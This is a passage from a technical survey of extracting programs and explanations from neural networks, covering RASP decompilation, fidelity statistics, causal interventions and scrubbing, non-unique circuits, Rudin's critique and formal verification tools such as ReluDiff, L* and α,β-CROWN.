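The program also shows why the numbers must not repeat. In the sequence 7, 3, 7, 9, two positions have a 7 before them, so the second operation would return an even mixture of 3 and 9. When Huang and colleagues allowed single tokens to repeat but not pairs, the extracted programs matched on two tokens instead of one. At training step 3,300, when that network was already almost perfect at all lengths, its program combined two selectors. By the end of training, accuracy was about the same, but an MLP had taken over part of the work by encoding three tokens at once.

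The figures for the copying program are hard to reconcile. Huang and colleagues report that the finished program is right on 100 per cent of inputs but matches the network on only 94 per cent. If the program is always right, the network must be wrong on the other 6 per cent, but they also report that the network is at least 99 per cent accurate at every length.

### Which networks yielded programs

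The networks had one, two or four layers and up to four heads per layer. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They also shifted the position numbers at random during training, so that the position vectors needed for longer inputs would be trained too. For each task they kept the network that did best on the longer inputs. Extraction used inputs of all lengths up to 150.

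The table gives one network per algorithmic task, with all figures in per cent:

| Task | Network's accuracy at 101–150 tokens | Match after pruning | Match of finished program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 98.4 | 98 | 99 |
| More common bit | 100.0 | 100 | 100 |
| The same for three interleaved strings | 97.9 | 97 | 97 |
| Sort | 100.0 | 95 | 90 |
| Count from one number to another | 94.8 | 90 | 92 |
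| Copy, no repeated tokens | 99.1 | 92 | 94 |
| Copy backwards, no repeated tokens | 99.2 | 96 | 95 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 99.7 | 94 | 91 |
| Copy, repeats allowed | 0.0 | none | none |
| Parity | 63.2 | none | none |
| Binary addition | 0.0 | none | none |

The method produced a program for all eight tasks where a network handled longer inputs, and failed on the other three. Success is judged by the match after pruning. Two further programs, from other networks for the interleaved and counting tasks, passed at that stage but fell to 80 and 86 per cent once primitives and simplified matrices were added.

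The second group of tasks used 17 formal languages, including the Tomita grammars. The network had to give the full set of symbols that could come next, rather than one next token. Networks generalised to longer strings on 14 of the languages. Nine of those 14 yielded programs, but none of the other three languages did.

One of the nine programs recognises correctly nested brackets up to four deep. It averages all the tokens so far to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. As in RASP's letter-counting program, the start marker makes it possible to recover the counts from these shares. A small MLP then allows an opening bracket only if fewer than four brackets are unclosed, a closing bracket only if at least one is unclosed, and the end of the sequence only if none are. No primitive matched the MLP, and Huang and colleagues inferred this rule from its outputs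 on sample inputs.

### What a failed extraction shows

The results are relevant to a 2024 conjecture by Hattie Zhou and colleagues that transformers trained on short inputs also work on longer ones when the task has a short RASP program. This is plausible because a rule such as "average all the tokens and pick the largest share" doesn't depend on input length. Later theory uses C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, without positions and with rounded values, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

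They conclude that networks that generalise often implement short programs, and the extracted programs are good evidence for this. They explain the failed extractions by arguing that networks that fail on longer inputs rely on tangled heuristics, so there is no short program to extract. But some of these networks may contain a short program that the method missed.

Evidence for the alternative comes from the five languages on which networks generalised but extraction failed. All five networks scored 100 per cent at every length, and the method failed because their layer normalisation could not be made linear. One of these languages is brackets nested up to three deep. Networks for depths 2, 4 and 12 all yielded programs based on counting brackets, and the depth 2 network was the same size as the one that failed. It would be surprising if only depth 3 lacked a short program. Huang and colleagues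 acknowledge that the method can miss a program for this reason but call it uncommon, although layer normalisation stopped it on five of the 14 languages. Another of the five supports their view, since theory predicts that C-RASP cannot express it.

Some of the failed extractions are uninformative because the networks had not learned the task. The addition network, for example, was right on only 50 per cent of inputs of the length it had trained on. For a better test, Huang and colleagues repeated the extraction on six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and mostly useless beyond 100, this time requiring the program to match the network only up to 50 tokens. Three of the six could then be decompiled. These three had a compact mechanism for the lengths they handled, and the original extraction failed because it also had to reproduce their erratic answers on longer inputs. For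 the other three, the match stayed near zero, which is consistent with the idea that they rely on tangled heuristics.

Huang and colleagues also pruned the failed networks with normal layer normalisation left in. Most still needed a large share of their connections, so normalisation alone does not explain the failures. But a failed search shows only that this pruning method found no short program in this language. Proving that none exists would require ruling out every short program in the language.

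Repeating the training with ten random starting points per task gives a less tidy picture than the main results. "Generalised" here means more than 90 per cent accuracy at 101 to 150 tokens:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Distinct pruned graphs | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
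| Sort | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

At least three of these 80 networks generalised without yielding a program, and at least three others yielded a program without generalising. The two properties are strongly linked, but one cannot safely infer either from the other in a particular network.

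### Programs and circuits

The pruning step uses ideas from circuit discovery, the usual way to study mechanisms inside a transformer. A circuit is a part of the network's computation graph that is enough to produce some behaviour. Researchers normally find circuits using inputs built from one template, such as sentences of the same length in which a name always appears in the same place. The resulting circuit consists of connections between particular components at particular positions, so it may not apply to a sentence with a different structure.

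In the copying task, the number to output next can be anywhere in the input. A circuit would need a connection from each possible position to the answer, so a circuit for 20-token inputs would need more connections than one for ten-token inputs. The program covers both lengths with one line, "the position whose `before` equals the current token", because the position is a variable.

A circuit also shows which connections matter but not what they compute. In the table above, the ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different pruned graphs among them, because different heads did the averaging, yet all ten gave the same program. The ten networks trained to sort had identical pruned graphs but gave two different programs.

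A program can therefore cover inputs of every length, as most specifications do, while a circuit for one template cannot. But Huang and colleagues checked the match between program and network only on samples of up to 150 tokens. The program for finding the most frequent letter is also correct on inputs of 10,000 letters, but their tests give no evidence about what the network would do at that length.

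## Measuring how faithful an extraction is

### When a test finds no disagreement

Most fidelity scores come from running the network and the extracted model on a sample of inputs and counting how often they agree. If they disagree on a fraction p of all inputs, the chance that they agree on all of n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. So if they agree on all n, the disagreement rate is at most about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

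If 10,000 inputs produce no disagreement, the limit is 0.03 per cent, which still allows about 300 disagreements in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million inputs.

The calculation assumes that the researchers chose the extracted model before the test. Suppose a method produces 20 candidates that each disagree with the network on 0.03 per cent of inputs, and each is tested on its own set of 10,000 inputs. The chance that at least one passes without a disagreement is about 64 per cent. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes a similar problem with circuits, where researchers choose a circuit by its score and then report its size and faithfulness. Testing the final choice on fresh inputs avoids this problem.

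The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. It doesn't cover an attacker, who needs to find only one input on which the network and the extraction disagree and can then submit it every time.

### Inputs unlike the sample

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured how well a simplified model's agreement with the original on familiar inputs carries over to unfamiliar ones. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 correctly nested strings, with 20 kinds of bracket and a nesting depth of up to 10. They tested the transformers on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used it to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

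They then simplified the second layer's attention. One method used 1,000 training strings to calculate the most important directions in the query and key vectors, and kept only those few. Another replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster, much as early researchers did when they extracted automata. A third switched to hard attention, in which the head attends only to the highest-scoring position.

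| Test strings | Network's accuracy | Agreement, fewer directions or clusters | Agreement, hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing | 100% | close to 100%, even with four directions | high |
| New patterns | almost 100% | clearly lower | high |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% | clearly lower | lower |

The reduced vectors kept coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which were enough for familiar strings. With eight directions, the simplified network did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded, so an analyst who relied on it would underestimate the original. The version with hard attention was slightly more accurate than the original on deep strings and would lead the analyst to overestimate it.

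Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer transformers that predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured agreement with the original network only on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that matters for repeating a word from earlier in the function, which appears to be an induction head, the copying mechanism described in the previous section. Reducing its vectors from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent on Java, and to as little as 61 per cent on the other languages. Agreement was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because other clues in real code help to predict the brackets.

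These experiments changed only one component at a time, and Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects.

### The same answers by different steps

Even agreement on every input leaves open how the network arrives at its answers. These two programs both add three digits:

```
Program A:  s = x + y    return s + z
Program B:  t = y + z    return x + t
```

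Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely an extracted model's internal steps match the network's. Comparing outputs cannot measure it, because two programs can return the same result for all 1,000 possible inputs even if only one of them computes x + y as an intermediate step. Researchers therefore change values inside the network and observe the effects.

Ablation is the simplest way to do this. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) distinguishes three versions: setting a component's activations to zero, setting them to their average, and replacing them with the activations from another random input. The choice can change the result. Suppose a unit's value is close to 10 for every input. It carries almost no information, but later layers may depend on that 10 as a constant. Setting it to zero could ruin the network's answers and make the unit look important, while a value from another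 input would also be close to 10 and change little.

Ablating one component at a time can also mislead. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a small network whose three hidden components contribute x, −x and x when the input x lies between 0 and 1, so the output is x. Removing any one component changes the output to 0 or 2x, so a search that removes one at a time keeps all three. But the first two cancel out, so removing both would leave the output unchanged.

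An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim, that a certain place in the network holds a certain intermediate result. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network works like Program A and stores x + y at a location L:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L.
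2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite L with the recorded activations.
3. Compare the output with the hypothesis. If L holds x + y, the overwritten value stands for 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, since the network would normally return 6. But it doesn't rule out Program B. If L holds y + z, the overwritten value stands for 11, and the output is 1 + 11, which is also 12. A different source input separates the two:

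| Input | Values at L taken from | Output if L holds x + y | Output if L holds y + z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 15 |

If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and a similar test locates z, then Program A is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that every intervention on the program's variables has a matching intervention on the network with the same result. A computer could try all one million pairs here. For larger networks, researchers run a random sample of interventions and report the share that come out as predicted, so the 3/n limit applies to this score too.

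Geiger and colleagues contrast the method with probing, in which researchers train a small model to read a value such as x + y from the activations. A probe can find the value at a location that has no effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues also applied interchange interventions to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network based on BERT, an early transformer, was 88 per cent accurate and partly followed the logical structure used to label the data. The other, an LSTM, was 46 per cent accurate and showed no such structure.

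### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of a whole network includes claims about which parts matter, what each part represents and which inputs it depends on. Causal scrubbing tests these claims together by making every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is correct.

In Redwood Research's example, an input consists of three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, the output depends on whether either check succeeds, and component C is irrelevant. If this is right, then for the input (5, 6, 7), A's activations could just as well come from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B's could come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's from any input. If the network instead uses the exact size of the first number, these replacements will change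 its output and the explanation will score worse.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. On their scale, 100 per cent means the network performs as well as it did before the replacements, and 0 per cent means it performs as badly as it would with randomly shuffled labels. The first part of their explanation described what three attention heads pass on to the output, and two further parts described how those heads obtain it. The first part scored 88 per cent when combined with one of the further parts, 84 per cent with the other and 72 per cent with both. A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, so it can fail in more ways.

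The second test examined induction heads in a two-layer language model without MLPs. The usual explanation is that the head matches only the current token. This explanation recovered 35 per cent of the performance on text where the heads' copying is likely to help. The score rose to 86 per cent when the researchers revised the explanation to let the head compare three consecutive tokens and to include more paths for the information.

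These percentages are hard to interpret, because nobody has established what score an explanation needs before one can rely on it. A score of 72 per cent doesn't mean that the explanation gives the network's answer 72 per cent of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that the typical circuit explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work which found that such scores are very sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how researchers do the ablation.

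A false explanation can also score highly. If two features always occur together in the data, the test does not show which one a component detects. And if a network has a crude rule and a second component that suppresses the rule where it does not apply, an explanation that omits the second component can look better than it is. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to an explanation in whatever way changes its score most. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later commented that its results were part of the reason the group gave up interpretability research. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size.

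### Several explanations that pass the same tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives perhaps the smallest example of an explanation that isn't unique. A network copies its input X (0 or 1) to two units, A and B, and outputs "A or B". Circuits that contain only A, only B or both all reproduce the network's answers perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Interventions on single units break the tie:

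| Test | Network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units passes all four tests, although it is the largest.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each classified every validation example correctly on their own. They then tried to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. A unit whose values are 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 could be an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as true, or an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. A reading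 counted as valid if its gates fitted the activations throughout the circuit. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

Even when the search started from an algorithm instead of a circuit, perfect scores on causal tests were not enough to identify which algorithm the network used. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and searched for units that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect scores on interchange interventions, including matches for both algorithms.

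Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one match in the search that starts from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

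These numbers may arise partly because two yes-or-no inputs allow only four combinations, apart from some added noise, so the tests have few distinct cases to check. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. The evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input statistics while keeping the task the same, using Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Its search found circuits that had different components but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

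Researchers have also run into this problem by accident. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two studies of the same model on the same algorithmic task that gave apparently valid explanations with contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between such explanations using criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and success on new data. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, and ask whether one should reject an explanation because it has one more unit than its rival.

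How much non-uniqueness matters depends on how the explanation is used. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the network with units A and B from reacting to X, and relies on the circuit that contains only A. Disabling A changes nothing, because B still carries the signal. Anyone who plans to edit or monitor a component needs to know about the alternative explanations, and so does an auditor who accepts an explanation as evidence of how a system reaches its decisions. Non-uniqueness also makes predictions about unfamiliar inputs less reliable, since explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on those inputs.

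Other uses don't require the extraction to match the network's mechanism. An extracted program can replace the network without showing how the network worked. A counterexample found with an extracted model is real once the network itself fails on it, even if the model is wrong about the mechanism. And if two extracted programs both provably give the network's answer on every input, a proof about the outputs of either one applies to the network.

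### Comparing two networks without explaining either

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. The method first makes variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a network's hidden activations are closer to those of one of its own variants or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the variant is always closer.

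To test the method on networks with known algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 different transformers, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Transformers built from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between transformers built from different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between those built from sorting programs and those built from counting programs. The method can therefore distinguish networks that give almost the same answers, and its score reflects how similar their algorithms are.

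On a task of completing sentences with the right name, average congruity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. Sun and Toneva hope that researchers will be able to explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that uses the same algorithm. But the method needs to know which components lie outside the circuit, so any mistakes in finding the circuit carry over. It also compares activations on a sample of inputs (here, 200 sentences), so high congruity does not prove that the two models always give the same answer.

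### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on extracted explanations in areas such as criminal justice and medicine at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of its behaviour.
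2. If the explanation matched the black box completely, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original.
3. If it does not match completely, it is wrong for some inputs. An explanation with 90 per cent agreement is wrong 10 per cent of the time.
4. Someone who cannot tell when the explanation is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.
5. People should therefore use models that are interpretable from the start.

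The last step also requires interpretable models that are accurate enough. Rudin argues that such models usually exist when the data consist of meaningful features. For example, a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use and that has more than 130 inputs.

COMPAS also illustrates the objection that an explanation can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Because of that correlation, a formula that uses race could predict the scores quite well even if COMPAS never sees race. The objection applies to any method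 that only compares outputs. Causal tests can answer it, but they require access to the inside of the model, and COMPAS is proprietary.

The second premise is less damaging to extraction than it sounds. Bastani and colleagues discarded the network once they had a tree they could verify, but they needed the network to find that tree. Rudin accepts that black boxes can be useful for discovery in this way. An exact match also doesn't always make the original unnecessary. The exact decision tree of a ReLU network computes the same function but may have more leaves than any computer can store, in which case the network is still the only practical way to compute that function.

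The fourth premise is the weakest, because it assumes that nobody knows where the explanation fails or by how much. Each of Thrun's rules for the robot arm came with a proof and applied only to specified joint settings. An explanation can also come with a proven limit on its error. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) notes that explanations of a network's behaviour around a single input are more faithful than explanations of the whole network, so narrowing the claim is often practical. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of such research as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network, and a simplification can leave out detail without being false.

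However, the argument is sound when the failures are unknown, as they are for the many extracted models whose only support is a fidelity score, including programs accepted at 90 per cent agreement. For tasks with meaningful features, Rudin's advice to train an interpretable model directly may make extraction unnecessary. The advice is less useful for language, because nobody has a readable model that performs as well as a large network.

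### Agreement on every relevant input

Verification requires the extracted model and the network to agree, exactly or within a known margin, on every input that the specification covers, but they don't have to work in the same way. A proof that Program A never returns more than 27 also applies to a network that works like Program B, because the two programs always return the same output.

Evidence from interventions is also not sufficient when it comes from a sample of inputs. For the recurrent parity network in an earlier section, interventions on short strings would always confirm that the hidden number tracks the parity, but with 64-bit numbers, the hidden number stops tracking it after about fifty symbols.

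Knowing the mechanism can still make agreement much easier to prove. In exact arithmetic, we can prove it for that network on strings of every length by checking only where the hidden number starts and how each symbol changes it. We know to check these only because we have the explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly requires a circuit to stay close to the network throughout a region of inputs, rather than only on a sample. We can also measure an explanation's faithfulness by how tight a bound it helps to prove.

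## When a proof about the extracted program holds for the network

Extraction attracts people who want proofs and who reason that if the program meets the specification and resembles the network, the network meets the specification too. Whether this inference is valid depends on what "resembles" means.

Suppose a controller reads a number x between 0 and 10 and outputs a command that must never exceed 10. Someone extracts the program "return 0.8x" and proves that it never commands more than 8. The network actually computes

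f(x) = 0.8x + 100·ReLU(x − 9.9).

The two outputs are identical on 99 per cent of the range, and the average gap between them is 0.05. But the network outputs 18 at x = 10, and it breaks the limit for every x above about 9.92. A hundred random tests would have a 45 per cent chance of missing all of these inputs. Even with high average agreement, the network can produce any output on a few inputs, and the specification covers those inputs too.

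### The margin argument

The reasoning becomes valid if a bound on the gap holds for every input. Let f be the network, p the program, L the limit and X a region of inputs:

if |f(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε and p(x) ≤ L − ε for every x in X, then f(x) ≤ L for every x in X.

In the example, the program never commands more than 8 and the limit is 10, so the gap must be at most 2 everywhere for the proof to hold for the network. If the network had a weight of 15 instead of 100, the gap would reach its maximum of 1.5 at x = 10, so the network could never command more than 9.5.

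The allowed gap can vary with the input. Where the program commands 3, a gap of 7 is acceptable. If the gap is larger than the margin allows, the network may still stay within the limit, since its command might be lower than the program's, but this argument can't prove that it does.

Classifiers need a different margin. If the program scores two classes 5.0 and 4.9 and the network scores them 4.9 and 5.0, each score differs by only 0.1, but the program and the network choose different classes. Their choices are guaranteed to match only where the program's top score leads by more than 2ε, because the network's score for that class may be ε lower and its score for another class ε higher.

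Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, require two networks to agree only on inputs where the first gives its answer a probability of at least δ. With softmax, the first network's score for that answer then exceeds its other scores by a margin of at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9 the margin is about 2.2, so a second network whose scores are all within 1.09 of the first's must give the same answer on those inputs. This does not guarantee agreement on inputs where the first network is less confident.

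The argument can also cover a controller that acts repeatedly. The drifting machine from the section on controllers changes x to 1.2x + a at each step, and the program a = −0.3x turns this into 0.9x. Suppose the network's action is always within 0.1 of the program's when x is between −1 and 1. The new x is then within 0.1 of 0.9x, so it is still between −1 and 1. The network therefore keeps the machine in that range for any number of steps, without a shield. With a gap of 0.2, x could reach 1.1 and the proof would fail.

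### How to bound the gap

An exactly translated program gives the same outputs as the network, at least in exact arithmetic. Examples are the decision tree of a ReLU network, the decision diagram of a binarised network and a correctly translated Transformer Program. If the exact model is too large or the extraction only approximates the network, verification also requires a proven bound on the difference between the program's outputs and the network's.

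*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) presents a tool that bounds the difference between the outputs of two networks with the same layout and slightly different weights, such as a network and a compressed copy. Bounding each network separately ignores the fact that both receive the same input. For x between −1 and 1, 2.1x lies between −2.1 and 2.1, and 2x lies between −2 and 2. These ranges alone allow a difference of up to 4.1, but for the same x the two never differ by more than 0.1.

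ReluDiff instead pairs each unit with its counterpart and bounds the difference between them, layer by layer. Applying ReLU to two numbers never moves them further apart, so when the weights differ only slightly, these bounds tend to be much tighter than bounds computed from separate ranges. If the final bound is still too loose, the tool checks sample inputs for a counterexample, then divides the input region and repeats the analysis on each part.

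Paulsen and colleagues first gave the tools an easy test, proving that a network matches an identical copy of itself. ReluDiff proved this in less than a second. ReluVal, an earlier verifier, ran out of time after several hours, and another, DeepPoly, could not prove it because its approximations were too coarse.

In the main experiments they compressed 49 networks by storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, and allowed 30 minutes per problem:

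| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Allowed gap | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.05 | 123 of 142 |
| Recognising activities from phone sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.25 | 100 of 100 |
| Handwritten digits, two smaller networks | 784 | 300 and 1,024 | 1 | 400 of 400 |
| Handwritten digits, largest network | 784 | 4,096 | 1 | 122 of 200 |

Neither of the other tools proved more than 413 of the 842 problems. All 78 failures on the largest network came from problems in which every pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels out of 255. ReluDiff proved all 100 problems in which only three pixels could change, by any amount. In both cases the bound covers only small variations of particular test images.

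VeryDiff, the tool by Teuber and colleagues, tracks differences more precisely. Its median speedup over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons on numerical gaps. Tracking differences did not help it prove that two networks always choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues also prove that finding an input on which two ReLU networks choose different classes is NP-complete, so no tool is likely to be fast in every case.

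These speedups depend on the two networks having similar weights. An extracted program usually has no units to pair with the network's, so comparing them requires a general verifier. One can build the program into the network as extra layers, subtract one output from the other, and use the verifier to bound the difference.

A set of test problems called LinearizeNN works in much this way. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe it in their report on an annual contest between verifiers. The network, with about 203,000 parameters, steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its developers approximated it by a set of linear formulas, each valid in its own region and each with an allowance for error. Every problem asks whether the network stays within the allowance throughout one region:

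Ax + b + lower allowance ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + upper allowance.

The developers turned this into a question about a single network by carrying the inputs through to the end and adding a layer that evaluates the linear formula. The network also contains an image generator, which turns four numbers (the aircraft's position, its heading and two that vary the scene) into a camera picture. A proof therefore covers only the pictures this generator can produce, and real cameras may produce others.

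### Faults are easier to confirm than guarantees

If the extracted program violates the specification on some input, running the network once on that input shows whether the network violates it too. If it does, the network has a real fault, however poorly the program matches it overall. If it doesn't, the program differs from the network on that input, which can then be used to correct the program.

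If the program has no violations, there is no counterexample to test on the network. For example, the program "return 0.8x" never exceeds the limit, but the network fails near x = 10. Confirming the guarantee for the network requires a bound that holds for every input, as in the margin argument.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Igor Khmelnitsky and colleagues, turns this asymmetry into a method. The specification is an automaton that accepts every permitted string, and the aim is to find a string that the network accepts and the specification forbids. For a network that recognises XML documents, for example, the specification might require every opening tag to be followed at some point by its closing tag. The method repeats these steps:

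1. L\*, the automaton-learning algorithm described earlier, queries the network and proposes an automaton.
2. A model checker, a program that compares automata exactly, looks for a string that the proposed automaton accepts and the specification forbids.
3. If there is one, run the network on it. If the network accepts the string, report a counterexample and stop. If it rejects the string, return it to L\* as a correction.
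4. If there is none, draw random strings and look for one that the network accepts and the proposed automaton rejects. Return any such string to L\*. If none turns up, report that the property is satisfied.

A reported counterexample is always a real violation, because the network has accepted the forbidden string. "Satisfied" means only that, with high probability, a random string is very unlikely to be a violation. The automaton accepts nothing forbidden, so any violation must be a string that the network accepts and the automaton rejects, and the random test in step 4 limits how common such strings can be.

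Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTMs on 30 random languages and wrote 138 specifications. Each specification permitted everything in the network's target language and some further strings, so every violation was a mistake by the network. They compared their method with random testing and with extracting a complete automaton before checking it, and stopped each run after ten minutes:

| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average queries to the network |
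|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method, which checks the specification early, worked much better than extracting a faithful automaton first. Its final automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319 when extracting first. But random testing found violations of at least 13 specifications for which the property-directed method found none, so when this method finds no violation, that is weak evidence that the network satisfies the specification.

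The automaton can also help find more faults related to a known one. One counterexample was the string "abcee", and "abce" formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore repeated "abce" between 1 and 100 times before the final "e", and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings. For 81 of the 109 counterexamples, they found loops that produced many violations.

In a second experiment, networks learned to recognise chains of contact along which an infection could spread, using records from places such as a hospital, a school and a conference. The specification required each person in a chain to have met the next one at some time. The seven networks averaged 99 per cent accuracy on test data, but all of them violated this specification. The property-directed method found the violations in 0.4 seconds on average, using automata with only two states, which would be useless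 as descriptions of the networks. Each counterexample was a chain of two people, whereas the valid chains used for training had at least five. The faults are therefore real, but they may not matter if the network only ever receives long chains.

### Verifying the network directly

A proof that bounds the gap between the extracted program and the network is already a proof about the network. Could a verifier then prove the specification for the network directly, without an extracted program?

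The standard early example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Reluplex, a verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, combined logical case analysis with linear programming. Verifying these networks originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some problems never finished. At VNN-COMP 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

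One of those three, α,β-CROWN, also won the competition. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For example, if a unit's total input z lies between −1 and 1, the output is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2. The tool uses these lines to derive upper and lower limits on the network's output as linear formulas in the network's inputs, and adjusts the lines' slopes to tighten the limits. If the limits are still too loose, it considers separately the cases where a unit is on and where it is off, since the ReLU is exactly linear in each. A graphics processor handles many cases at once.

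Keeping the inputs in the formulas also resolves the three-unit example that Thrun's interval analysis could not resolve, because the terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel and the output is exactly 1.

These are some of the results for α,β-CROWN that Ladner and colleagues report:

| Problems | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
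| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Digits and other small images | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image generator with a distance check | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Across the main track, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

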